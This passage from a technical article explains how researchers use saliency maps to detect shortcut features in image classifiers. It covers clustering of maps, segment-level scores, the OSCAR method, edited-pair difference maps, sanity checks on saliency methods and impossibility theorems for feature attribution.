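The researchers applied SpRAy to horse photos from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 images, and found four groups of maps. The classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older type of image classifier. In one group, it relied on the horse and rider, and in another on wooden hurdles and similar surroundings. In the other two, it relied on a source tag, a small caption near the edge of about a fifth of the horse photos. Editing photos confirmed that the classifier relied on the tag. Cutting it out greatly weakened the prediction of "horse", and adding one to a photo of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

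The researchers already knew about the tag from examining single maps, so finding it again was mainly a check on the method. They made a more impressive discovery about a second classifier, a deep neural network that only accepts square images. Software pads the borders of images with other shapes. For many aeroplane photos, the padding was plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers had missed this when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand, but SpRAy put the affected images in a separate group. Changing the style of padding strongly affected the network's output.

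The same method would work on difference maps. A rise of 1.0 in 20 of 100 cases would appear as a group of 20 maps, and equal numbers of +1.0 and −1.0 changes would form two groups instead of cancelling out.

However, SpRAy compares maps position by position, so its clusters still depend on where a feature appears. Hinns and Martens point out that a watermark in several positions would probably produce several clusters. This happened in the horse result, where the source tag formed one group for portrait photos and another for landscape photos. A person can easily recognise two groups as the same shortcut, but a device in ten places could split into ten small groups that each look like noise.

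### Scoring named parts of the image

Hinns and Martens deal with moving features by grouping saliency by what a pixel shows instead of where it is. Their Segment Attribution Tables take five steps:

1. A segmentation model outlines named parts of each image, such as "eyes", "mane" or "watermark".
2. A saliency method produces a map of the same image.
3. Software averages the saliency inside each outline and then takes the absolute value.
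4. It ranks the parts within each image, with 1 for the highest score.
5. It averages the scores or ranks for each name over all images.

The third step takes the absolute value of each image's watermark score before combining scores across images. Within one image, equal amounts of positive and negative saliency in the watermark cancel, giving a score of zero. Scores of +1.0 and −1.0 from different images both become 1.0, so they can't cancel. The table would therefore detect the third pattern in the earlier examples, but not its direction.

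When some images lack a part, its scores can be averaged in two ways. Relative aggregation averages only over the images in which the segmentation model found the part, whereas absolute aggregation averages over all images and scores the part zero where the model didn't find it. If a watermark appears in 20 of 100 images and scores 1.0 each time, its relative average is 1.0 and its absolute average is 0.2. The relative average is much better for finding rare shortcuts, provided it is reported with the number of images used to compute it.

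Absolute aggregation also mixes the classifier's behaviour with the segmentation model's. A part that the segmentation model often misses gets a low rank even if the classifier depends on it. Hinns and Martens compared six saliency methods on photos of chihuahuas. The methods largely agreed, but Hinns and Martens caution that this can be misleading because the missing parts come last in every ranking. Their significance tests use absolute aggregation. For each pair of parts, they use a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether one consistently outranks the other across the same images, and they apply the Holm correction because there are many comparisons.

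To test whether the tables can detect a planted shortcut, the researchers took a set of horse and zebra photos and added watermarks to some of the zebra photos. The watermarks had varying text and appeared in random corners. The researchers trained a network on each of several datasets with different shares of watermarked zebras, then computed tables for all the networks on watermarked test images. They also compared accuracy on test images with and without watermarks.

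| | From about 15% of zebras watermarked | At 25% | Above 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank of the watermark among 12 parts | Clearly high | About 2.3 | Levels off at about 1.5 |
| Difference in accuracy with and without watermarks | Small | 3.6 points | Grows to 50 points |

A difference of 50 points means the network judged only by the watermark. It classified every test image correctly when the zebras had watermarks, and called every animal a horse when they didn't.

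The tables revealed the shortcut before accuracy changed much, but accuracy is a coarse measure because it changes only when the model's prediction for an image switches between "horse" and "zebra". Hinns and Martens had edited pairs, the same test images with and without watermarks. The average change in the logit across these pairs, which they don't report, might have revealed the shortcut just as early.

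The ranks are also a poor measure of the size of the effect. The watermark's average rank was less than one place better for the network that lost 50 points than for the one that lost 3.6. The training sets had different shares of watermarked images, but the test images used for the tables all had the watermark. The experiment therefore shows that the method can detect weak reliance on a watermark, but not that it can find a watermark that appears in only a small share of the images studied.

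The segmentation model also has to be given the names of things to look for. Hinns and Martens gave it 12, including "watermark". This isn't a problem with edited pairs, because the researcher chose the feature and already has its outline. Clustering is better for shortcuts that nobody suspects.

### Shortcuts that have no outline

A chest X-ray model might use a patient's sex as a shortcut. Networks can predict sex from an X-ray, but nobody can paste it in, and there may be no single place where it shows. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, designed a method called OSCAR for such shortcuts. It compares saliency across models rather than across edited pairs, and it needs three of them:

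- the audited model, which predicts a disease and may use the shortcut
- a balanced model, trained to predict the same disease on data where sex gives little or no information about it
- an attribute model, trained to predict sex

OSCAR divides each saliency map into regions, such as the squares of a grid. It averages the saliency in each region and ranks the regions. It then takes each region's median rank over all test images, which gives one list of ranks for each model. If the audited model uses sex as a shortcut, its list should resemble the attribute model's.

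Some resemblance is to be expected anyway, because all three models may give high ranks to the middle of the chest. OSCAR removes this with a partial correlation. It predicts the audited model's ranks from those of the balanced model, does the same for the attribute model, and correlates what is left over. If $r_{TA}$ is the correlation between the audited and attribute models, and $r_{TB}$ and $r_{AB}$ are their correlations with the balanced model, the result is

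$$\rho = \frac{r_{TA} - r_{TB}\, r_{AB}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{TB}^2)(1 - r_{AB}^2)}}$$

With $r_{TA} = 0.6$, $r_{TB} = 0.8$ and $r_{AB} = 0.75$, the partial correlation is zero, so the balanced model accounts for all of the resemblance. With $r_{TA} = 0.8$ and $r_{TB} = r_{AB} = 0.5$, the partial correlation is 0.73.

Achara and colleagues tested three tasks: detecting blond hair in photos of celebrities (CelebA), fluid around the lungs in X-rays (CheXpert) and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans (ADNI). For the first two tasks, they trained the audited models on about 10,000 images, with only 25 in each group that broke the pattern, such as blond men. The partial correlations for ResNet50, a standard network, were 0.96 to 0.97 for hair, 0.90 to 0.92 for lung fluid and 0.89 for Alzheimer's. The correlations for hair were stable when the researchers retrained the celebrity models from different random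 starting points.

They then added more images that broke the pattern, until these made up 40% of the training data. The partial correlation fell from strongly positive to negative for hair, and moved towards zero for lung fluid. The researchers interpret this as a difference between localised and diffuse shortcuts. Signs of gender in a cropped face appear in particular places, such as the lower face, so a model trained on better data can learn to rank those places lower. Signs of sex in an X-ray, such as the shadow of breast tissue, may extend over much of the image and overlap with the areas the model needs.

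This interpretation is plausible but not well established. For lung fluid, a second network (InceptionV3) did reach a small negative value. The researchers concede that the fluid has no fixed position, which could make its maps look diffuse. A negative value can also come from a tiny difference. As the training data becomes more balanced, the audited model may become almost identical to the balanced one, leaving little to correlate. For example, with $r_{TB} = 0.99$, $r_{AB} = 0.5$ and $r_{TA} = 0.45$, the numerator is only −0.045, but the partial correlation is −0.37.

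OSCAR's permutation test probably overstates how certain the correlations are, because it shuffles the regions as if they were independent observations. The main experiments used Grad-CAM, which gives only 49 cells for ResNet50. Dividing the enlarged map into squares of 16 by 16 pixels gives 196 regions but far fewer than 196 independent values. The researchers also report confidence intervals from resampling the images, and these don't assume that the regions are independent.

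Achara and colleagues obtained better evidence by changing the models' behaviour. They reduced the weight of regions that the audited model shared with the attribute model, and increased the weight of those it shared with the balanced model. They measured accuracy in the group where the model did worst. As a control, they shifted the weights to the wrong places.

| Task and network | Unchanged | Reweighted regions | Weights in the wrong places |
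|---|---|---|---|
| Hair, ResNet50 | 20.8% | 74.8% | 21.1% |
| Hair, InceptionV3 | 17.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% |
| Lung fluid, ResNet50 | 25.9% | 30.3% | 21.2% |
| Lung fluid, InceptionV3 | 34.6% | 33.4% | 26.1% |

The large gain for hair with ResNet50 suggests that OSCAR found regions that contributed to the shortcut. The small or absent gains for lung fluid could mean that the shortcut is diffuse or that the map failed to locate it.

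OSCAR requires roughly aligned images, and because it uses medians, it can miss a shortcut that affects only a minority of them. For example, a source tag in a fifth of the photos might not change the median rank of any region. Achara and colleagues suggest combining OSCAR with methods that first search for unusual subsets of the data.

### Averaging over retrained models

All of these summaries combine maps from different inputs. Training is a separate source of variation, because it starts from random weights and presents the images in a random order. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave explains that because of this randomness, one published set of instructions can produce a range of models, so he and his colleagues audited hundreds of models instead of one.

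Averaging a difference map over retrained models shows what a training procedure tends to produce. Suppose saliency over an added pacemaker rises by 0.8, 0.9, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.0 in five models. The average is 0.5, which describes none of them well. If a hospital uses the fifth model, the average is a poor guide to how that model behaves, but it indicates that retraining on the same data could introduce the shortcut.

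Lapuschkin and colleagues did something similar for a network that learned to play the video game Breakout. They measured the average saliency of the ball, the paddle and the tunnel through the wall throughout six training runs, and divided each by the average for the whole screen. Their plot shows every run and the average of all six, so readers can see whether the runs agree. The scores also follow each object as it moves, which a pixel-wise average could not do.

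A researcher with several models and many cases should first average over cases for each model and then compare the models. Five models and 100 edited pairs give 500 difference maps, but only five independent results about the training procedure. Retraining doesn't remove errors that the saliency method introduces for every model.

### Choosing a summary

The best summary depends on how the shortcut is distributed over images and cases, which the researcher may not know in advance.

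| Kind of shortcut | Suitable summary | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Same place in most images | Pixel-wise average with spread | Requires aligned images and a consistent sign |
| Same place in a minority of images | Clustering | Someone has to interpret the clusters |
| Moves around, but has a known outline | Segment scores, or maps shifted to align the feature | Misses features that nobody named |
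| Spread over the image, or invisible to people | OSCAR | Requires two more models and a label for the attribute |
| Varies between training runs | Average over retrained models, with each run shown | Doesn't describe any one model |

Plotting one region score per patient is a sensible first step for an added pacemaker, because it requires no alignment between patients and shows both rare effects and effects of opposite sign. If the scores fall into two groups, clustering the maps within each group can show whether saliency also changed elsewhere in the chest.

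## Why are saliency methods considered unreliable, and does subtraction help?

Averaging over many patients shrinks errors that differ from case to case, and subtraction removes errors that are the same in both maps of a pair. If a saliency method highlights every patient's collarbones whatever the model does, the collarbones appear in both maps, so subtracting one map from the other removes them. Some of the known faults of saliency methods cancel this way, but others appear only where the edit changed something, which is the area the researcher is examining.

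### Noise in a difference map

Suppose each map contains random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the noise at a given pixel has correlation $r$ between the two maps. The variance of the difference is $\sigma^2 + \sigma^2 - 2r\sigma^2$, so its standard deviation is

$$\sigma_{\text{diff}} = \sigma\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

| Correlation of the noise | Noise in the difference map, relative to one map |
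|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 |

Subtracting one saliency map from the other reduces noise only if the noise in the two maps has a correlation above 0.5. For example, adding a pacemaker to an image could raise a pixel's saliency by 0.5 when the noise in each map has a standard deviation of 0.4. If the correlation is 0.9, the noise in the difference falls to 0.18 and the rise is easy to see, but if the correlation is zero, the noise grows to 0.57 and hides the rise.

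The correlation between the noise in the two maps probably varies across the image. Far from the pacemaker, the network does almost the same computation both times, so the noise should be similar, but around the device it may be quite different. If the correlation is 0.95 in the far lung and 0.3 around the device, the noise in the difference is 0.32 times that of a single map in the far lung and 1.18 times around the device. Taking absolute values then makes the area around the device look nearly four times as bright as the far lung, even if the model ignores pacemakers.

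The formula also assumes equal noise in both maps. If the edit doubles the noise, the difference map has 1.18 times the noise of the original map, even with a correlation of 0.9. The easiest way to find the actual noise in the difference map is to make several placebo edits in the same place and calculate how much their difference maps vary.

### Maps that hardly depend on the model

A saliency map that stays the same when the model changes can't explain what the model learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used two tests to check for this problem.

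For the first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones in stages, from the output layer down to the input, and compared the map at each stage with the original. One of their networks, the standard image classifier Inception v3, took 17 stages. For the second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should look different from those of a network trained on the true labels.

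Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed even after every layer had random weights. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. After several stages of randomisation, a viewer could still make out the bird from the photo in their maps, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But when the researchers kept the signs of the scores, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

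Subtraction doesn't fix a saliency method whose output is independent of the model. If the map is a function $g$ of the image alone, the difference map is $g(x^{+}) - g(x)$, which depends only on the edit. It will mark the pacemaker for every model, even an untrained one.

Methods that multiply a gradient by the pixel's value have a milder version of this problem. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied an image by random numbers in place of gradients and found that the image's own structure dominated the result, especially in images with many zeros. If both images in an edited pair are multiplied by the same random gradient $u_i$, the difference between their maps is $(x_i^{+} - x_i)\,u_i$. This is zero except on the pixels the edit changed, so random numbers produce a sharp outline of the device on a blank background, which a viewer could easily mistake for a perfect result.

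This shows up in the signs of the differences. Suppose the device covers 400 pixels, each 0.6 brighter than before, and the gradients have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The absolute differences add up to about 190, but the signed differences typically add up to within 12 of zero because about half are negative.

### Were the tests fair?

The argument about signs began with an earlier paper by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, which reported that trained networks and networks with random weights give similar maps. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who helped invent Integrated Gradients, defended the method in a note about that paper. They attributed the similarity to two choices in the paper's analysis.

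Maps computed with different weights looked more similar than they were because the comparison dropped the signs of the scores and counted pixels whose score is zero by construction. Nearly 80% of a typical handwritten digit image is black, and with a black reference input, black pixels score zero under any weights. When two maps share that many zeros, their rank correlation is close to 1 even if the other scores are unrelated. Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, and the correlation between the absolute scores dropped to about 0.4. Multiplying a digit by two unrelated sets of random numbers gives an average correlation of 0.424 between the absolute values, so the remaining similarity came from the digit and not from the weights. When they also kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero.

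Sundararajan and Taly claimed only that this experiment didn't show saliency methods to be untrustworthy, not that the methods can be trusted. Their point about zeros applies to difference maps. A researcher who correlates the maps of an original and an edited X-ray should leave out pixels that equal the reference in both images, or the maps will seem more alike than they are.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, raised a more basic objection. When an image contains only a handwritten digit, a good map of a trained classifier should highlight the digit, but an untrained network may also respond mostly to it. The two maps could then look alike even though both are correct, and the saliency method would wrongly fail the test. In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained model learns and which images the researcher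 tests.

They therefore designed tasks in which a trained and an untrained network ought to have different maps:

- In one, a network had to tell whether the bottom half of a digit was missing.
- In another, each image contained a digit and possibly a rectangle or circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the added shape, both with 99% accuracy.
- In a third, two photos appeared side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. This network's accuracy was about 77%.

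In Yona and Greenfeld's examples, guided backpropagation and plain gradients both highlighted the relevant object and gave clearly different maps for the untrained network. They conclude that the original tests give no reason to prefer one method over the other, and that a fair version of the test may be too easy to separate good methods from bad ones. But their evidence comes mostly from looking at example maps, and a method can pass on these tasks and still be a poor guide on X-rays.

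Adding a pacemaker to an X-ray has the same weakness as a test that uses a digit on a black background. The pacemaker is new and conspicuous, so saliency over it may rise in an untrained network as well as in one that relies on it. A placebo object with the same contrast and outline gives the method something else to highlight, as the second photo does.

### Problems with randomising the weights

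Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two problems with the procedure itself.

One problem with the weight-randomization test is that it favors noisy maps. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps partly with the structural similarity index, which is high if two maps vary together within small patches. Random noise doesn't vary with any other map, so a map of pure noise gets an almost perfect score for changing when the weights are randomized. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, and Binder and colleagues think this helps to explain why gradient maps did so well on the test.

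Second, randomising the weights in the upper layers leaves much of the model unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to a stretch of lake or grass, the upper layers can't either, so a faithful map should leave that area dark both before and after randomisation. Many networks also have skip connections, which copy a signal past a layer unchanged. Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of ResNet-34, which has these connections, and the logits for its 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the old ones. The predictions had hardly changed, so the maps shouldn't have changed much either.

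They also compared the methods on a different test. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each image with blurred copies, one after another, and measured how fast the predicted probability fell. Over 1,000 photos and three networks, guided backpropagation and several variants of LRP clearly beat plain gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. Guided backpropagation thus comes out near the bottom when researchers randomise the model and ahead of the gradient methods when they damage the image. (Several of these researchers had helped to develop LRP. They also acknowledge that blurred patches make unnatural images and that a different way of covering patches would give different results.)

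Binder and colleagues agree that changing a model should change its maps, but they recommend using the randomisation test only to detect whether there is any effect, not to rank the methods that pass.

Researchers can also run the test on a difference map by computing the map for both the trained classifier and a copy with random weights. If saliency over the pacemaker increases by about the same amount in both, the map reflects the edit and is useless as evidence. If the increase disappears in the random copy, the method has met a minimum requirement. A difference map made of noise would also pass, so researchers should first check that the increase is larger than the one placebo edits produce. It also helps to check whether the random copy's score still responds to the pacemaker, because if it does, some saliency there is correct.

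### Edges that cancel and edges that don't

Adebayo and colleagues noticed that the maps from guided backpropagation look a lot like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model. They worked out why this happens in a tiny network that slides one 3 by 3 filter over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest.

Away from the image's border, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby filter results are positive. In a uniform area, the same ones are positive everywhere, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge, different ones are positive, so the gradient changes. The edge therefore shows up in the saliency map even if the filter's weights are random. Something similar may happen in deeper networks.

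Subtracting the saliency maps of an edited pair partly helps. The ribs, diaphragm and heart have the same edges in both images. If the filter results around them are also positive in the same places, their saliency in this small network is identical and cancels exactly. In a deep network it cancels approximately, as long as the edit doesn't affect how the upper layers use those edges.

The pacemaker's outline is in only one of the two images, so its saliency remains after subtraction. The difference map can therefore be more misleading than the single map it came from. The single map also shows many other bright outlines, from which the viewer can at least tell that the method responds to edges, but subtraction removes them.

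Subtraction also fails to cancel the saliency of anatomy that the editor moves. Suppose the heart's border has a saliency of 1.0 at pixel 100 in the original, and a generative editor shifts the border by one pixel. The difference is −1.0 at pixel 100 and +1.0 at pixel 101. Summing the signed differences over the region gives zero, but the difference map still shows a bright line along the heart, and summing absolute values would give a false gain of 2.0. Where the device covers a rib, the difference map also includes the loss of the rib's edge.

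Subtraction cancels real dependence along with the artefacts. Suppose $a$ represents the heart and $b$ the pacemaker. A classifier with the score $2a + 3b$ uses both, while one with the score $3b$ uses only the pacemaker. With gradient times input, adding the pacemaker gives the difference map $(0, 3)$ for both classifiers. So a dark heart in a difference map doesn't show that the model ignores the heart.

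### Small changes and constant shifts

Adebayo and colleagues mention two groups that found ways to manipulate saliency maps, one led by Ghorbani and the other by Kindermans. Ghorbani's group searched for changes to an image that are too small to notice and leave the prediction the same, but produce a very different map.

For example, suppose a model's input is a single pixel $x$ and its score is $10 \cdot \max(0, x - 0.5)$. When $x$ goes from 0.499 to 0.501, the score rises only from 0 to 0.01, but the gradient jumps from 0 to 10. The difference map would show a huge gain in saliency for an edit that barely changed the score. Integrated Gradients with a reference of zero gives 0 and then 0.01, because its attributions must add up to the difference in score between the input and the reference. This constraint offers less protection with many pixels, since large gains and losses can add up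 to the same small total.

Subtraction can't cancel this kind of instability, because the difference map measures how the saliency map changes when the input changes. Ghorbani and colleagues looked for the worst possible changes, and an ordinary edit is unlikely to be one of them. But ordinary changes can have large effects too. In *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning*, Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2022) blurred a photo of a man with a fish and computed Grad-CAM maps for the class "fish". The table shows the network's confidence in "fish" and each map's correlation with the map for the sharp photo. "Fine-tuned" means that the network had further training on blurred images.

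| Blur | Regular: confidence | Regular: correlation | Fine-tuned: confidence | Fine-tuned: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 16 | 0.39 | −0.31 | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| 24 | 0.04 | −0.20 | 0.56 | −0.33 |
| 32 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.13 |

At a blur of 16, the fine-tuned network was still 94% confident, but its map had little in common with the sharp photo's map and highlighted irrelevant areas instead of the fish. Zhang and colleagues treat the sharp photo's map as the correct one. But the network may have used other evidence once the fish was blurred, in which case the new map was accurate, though surprising to people. The correlation can't show which explanation is right. For a researcher with an edited pair, the table is mainly a reason to check the editor's side effects, because a moderate loss of sharpness can rearrange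 a map without changing the output much.

Kindermans and colleagues added a constant to every pixel of an image and adjusted the network's first layer to subtract it. The adjusted network has the same output and gradients for the shifted image as the original network has for the original image. But gradient times input gives a different saliency map, because it multiplies the gradients by the shifted pixel values. Integrated Gradients also changes unless its reference input is shifted by the same constant.

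Here subtraction sometimes works. If $c$ is the constant, gradient times input gains an extra $c$ times the gradient in each map, so the difference map gains

$$c \left( \frac{\partial S(x^{+})}{\partial x_i} - \frac{\partial S(x)}{\partial x_i} \right)$$

For a linear model, the two gradients are equal, so the error vanishes. With $f = 2a + 3b$, a shift of 1 changes the maps from $(2, 0)$ and $(2, 3)$ to $(4, 3)$ and $(4, 6)$, but their difference is still $(0, 3)$. With $f = ab$, adding the pacemaker changes the heart's gradient from 0 to 1, so the error remains. The difference is $(1, 1)$ without the shift and $(2, 1)$ with it.

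Such shifts in pixel values are routine. *When Explanations Lie*, a tutorial on testing saliency maps for the medical imaging conference MICCAI, scales its chest X-rays from −1 to 1, so black is −1 and zero is grey. Anyone who copies an all-zero reference image from a project that scales its images from 0 to 1 unintentionally changes the reference from black to grey.

### The choice of reference, and of method

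For a linear model, the difference map doesn't depend on the reference input. Each pixel's score is its weight times its difference from the reference, so subtracting one map from the other leaves the weight times the change in the pixel. If the model's features interact, only the sum of the scores in the difference map is guaranteed not to depend on the reference. The table shows Integrated Gradients for $f = ab$, where the pacemaker counts only if the heart looks enlarged. Both maps use the same reference.

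| Reference input | Heart's share of the difference | Pacemaker's share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros (black) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| All 0.5 (grey) | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| The original X-ray | 0 | 1.00 | 1 |

All three pass the completeness check and are calculated correctly. Whether the pacemaker accounts for half of the increase or all of it depends on the choice of reference, which many papers mention only briefly. A researcher making a claim about location should at least repeat the calculation with a second reference and report whether the claim still holds.

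Different saliency methods disagree because they measure different things, so disagreement between their difference maps doesn't prove that one of the methods is broken. But a researcher who tries six methods and publishes the clearest map has a good chance of finding at least one that appears to highlight the added feature, such as a pacemaker.

Agreement between saliency methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the methods are closely related. Adebayo and colleagues point out that for ReLU networks without bias terms, and with an all-zero reference, DeepLIFT and one form of LRP are equivalent to gradient times input, so matching maps from all three count as one piece of evidence. The MICCAI tutorial compares its own code for Integrated Gradients with that of a standard library and finds a correlation of 0.9998 between the two maps. This rules out most programming errors,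 but not faults in the method itself, which both maps would share. Plain occlusion is a better check because it uses no gradients.

### The impossibility theorems

The failures so far concern particular methods or experiments. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a result about every method that is both complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP.

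"Linear" here describes the method, not the model. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, a linear method gives each feature the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Completeness requires this score to equal the function's value at the actual input minus its value at the reference. The function's behavior between these two points, or just beyond the actual input, doesn't affect the score.

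The table shows three models whose only feature is the brightness of the pacemaker, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully visible), with a reference of 0.

| How the score changes as brightness goes from 0 to 1 | Pacemaker's saliency | Effect of dimming the pacemaker slightly |
|---|---|---|
| Climbs to 1 at half brightness, then stays there | 1 | None |
| Stays at 0 until half brightness, then climbs to 1 | 1 | Score falls |
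| Climbs to 2 at half brightness, then drops to 1 | 1 | Score rises |

Nobody could tell these models apart from the saliency score, although they respond to a small change in three different ways. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such models exist for any input, any feature and any saliency score, under two conditions:

1. The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the reference lies at least partly outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
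2. The class of possible models is flexible enough to include models that behave in a chosen way near the input and are made of straight pieces elsewhere. Ordinary ReLU networks meet this condition.

They treat the user as someone running a test. Take a user who wants to know whether a model's output is sensitive to a watermark. Sensitivity, in the statistical sense, is the probability that the test detects a dependence when there is one, and specificity is the probability that it gives the all-clear when there isn't. A coin toss has 0.5 for each, and someone who always answers "yes" has 1 and 0. In both cases the two numbers add up to 1. The theorem states that for any test based only on the saliency scores, they add up to at most 1:

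$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

In the paper, "no better than random guessing" describes the worst case, as both numbers are worst cases over all models in the class. The theorem implies that a user has no guarantee of doing better than chance unless they know something more about the model or how it was trained. A user with an actual hospital classifier might still be right more than half the time, because training might rarely produce the worst-case models.

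Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three datasets of small images, training ten networks on each and checking 20 examples per network. To test whether a feature mattered, they varied it by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the output. For almost all datasets, Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing, both at detecting sensitivity and at predicting whether increasing a feature would raise the output. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a simple linear model around the input) often did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

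The image results are weaker evidence against this comparison than they seem, because each "feature" was a single pixel. Changing one pixel of a photo by a tenth of its range barely affects most classifiers, so there was little to detect. A pacemaker covers hundreds of pixels, and adding one changes their brightness a great deal. But Bilodeau and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of features, so using a larger feature isn't enough to avoid it.

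### Does the theorem apply to edited pairs?

Whether subtraction helps depends on the question. In the table of three models, the original input has no pacemaker and its saliency is 0, so the difference is 1 for every model. This correctly measures the effect of adding the pacemaker, which raised each score by 1. It doesn't show what would happen if the pacemaker were fainter, which is the kind of question the theorem is about.

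Using the original X-ray as the reference makes the distinction formal. If the question is about the change from the original to the edited copy, the reference lies inside the range of changes being considered, so the first condition fails and the theorem no longer applies. For a single added feature, completeness then guarantees the right answer, but that answer is just the change in the model's output.

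Bilodeau and colleagues recommend something close to this. They advise users to define their question precisely and then answer it by running the model many times on changed inputs. They also calculate how many runs a guarantee requires. Suppose the output can't change by more than $L$ per unit of change in the feature, and the user wants to detect an effect of at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere within a distance $\delta$. With $n$ random trials, the test never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

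$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five runs detect 92% of real effects of a single feature. The number of runs needed rises steeply with the number of features, and is estimated at roughly 20,000 for ten watermark pixels that can vary independently. An edited pair needs only two runs because it tests one particular change rather than every possible one.

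*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents a different impossibility result, which holds even for very simple functions if they contain a group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features instead of single ones. This suits an added object such as a pacemaker well, because its pixels appear and disappear together and we don't need to know how a method divides credit among them. Scoring the device as one unit is different from adding up its pixel scores afterwards, because those scores already reflect how the method divided credit between the device and the heart.

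### Tests on medical images and newer networks

The best-known tests on medical images are in *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun et al., 2021). Eight saliency methods went through weight randomisation and several other tests on chest X-rays, and every method failed at least one. One test compared the maps with areas experts had marked as abnormal. If a classifier relies on a shortcut, a faithful map of it would fail that test too, so some of the failures may be due to the classifiers rather than the saliency methods.

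Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks. Many newer image models are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and let every patch exchange information with every other. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces one called HiT, whose predictions come with patch-level maps. The paper applies the randomisation procedure of Adebayo and colleagues to these maps and reports low similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, though the similarity is somewhat higher with ordinary correlation than with rank correlation. It takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model uses. By Binder and colleagues' argument, this conclusion is too strong, because passing the test shows only that the weights affect the map. The result also concerns maps built into one unusual design, not gradients or Grad-CAM applied to a standard transformer.

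Difference maps should be read more cautiously for transformers, for two reasons. Transformers have skip connections throughout, so randomising a layer may leave much of the prediction intact, as in ResNet-34. Distant patches also exchange information from the first layer on, so a pacemaker near the shoulder can alter the saliency of a patch at the bottom of the lung, and less of the map may cancel in the subtraction.

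### The best case for saliency methods

Critics have arguably often asked too much of saliency methods. The early randomisation results depended partly on discarding the signs of the saliency values and on using images with only one object. The impossibility theorem covers the worst possible model. And when Binder and colleagues blurred the patches that saliency maps ranked highest, the prediction score fell quickly for the best methods, which would be unlikely if their maps were unrelated to the model.

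Edited pairs also make interpretation easier, because the researcher knows which pixels changed and doesn't have to interpret a whole map from scratch. The unchanged anatomy provides a comparison, the sum of a complete map can be checked against the output change, and placebo edits and randomised weights show what the method does when there is nothing to find. Suppose the signed saliency over the pacemaker rises by 0.8 logits in the trained classifier, by 0.1 after a placebo edit and not at all in a classifier with random weights. None of the faults above would easily explain all three results.

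This is a good argument for a limited use of difference maps, but it doesn't show that they divide the change correctly between locations. If the output rose by 1.0 and the map puts 0.8 on the device and 0.2 on the heart, the checks support the total and the presence of some effect at the device, but not the split. With a grey reference instead of a black one, the split might have been 0.9 and 0.1. The split is the only information the map adds to the output change, so a claim that relies on it needs a separate experiment on the model.

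## Do the maps respond correctly when the added feature's importance is known?

A difference map gives a false alarm if saliency rises over an added pacemaker that the model ignores, and a miss if saliency stays the same over one that the model relies on. Nobody knows in advance which features a real hospital classifier relies on, but researchers can measure both errors by training their own model in a way that fixes how much the added feature matters.

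### Objects pasted into scenes

Yang and Kim built a benchmark called BAM to compare maps with and without an added object. They cut objects such as backpacks, birds and dogs out of photos and pasted them at random positions into photos of scenes such as bedrooms and corn fields. Each object was between a third and half the size of the scene. The dataset has 100,000 images, 1,000 for each combination of ten kinds of object and ten kinds of scene. Yang and Kim left out scene photos that already contained any of the ten kinds of object.

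They trained two classifiers on these images, one to name the object and one to name the scene. Every kind of object appears equally often in every kind of scene, so the objects are no help in naming the scene. To confirm this, they removed either the object or the scene from the test images:

| Test images | Accuracy of object classifier | Accuracy of scene classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Object in scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
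| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy. The scene classifier did slightly better without the objects, and its confidence rose for most of the images it had classified correctly. (The text gives this share as 86.7%, but the table seems to list that figure for the object classifier and 79.5% for the scene classifier.) Yang and Kim conclude that an object matters less to the scene classifier than the part of the scene it covers.

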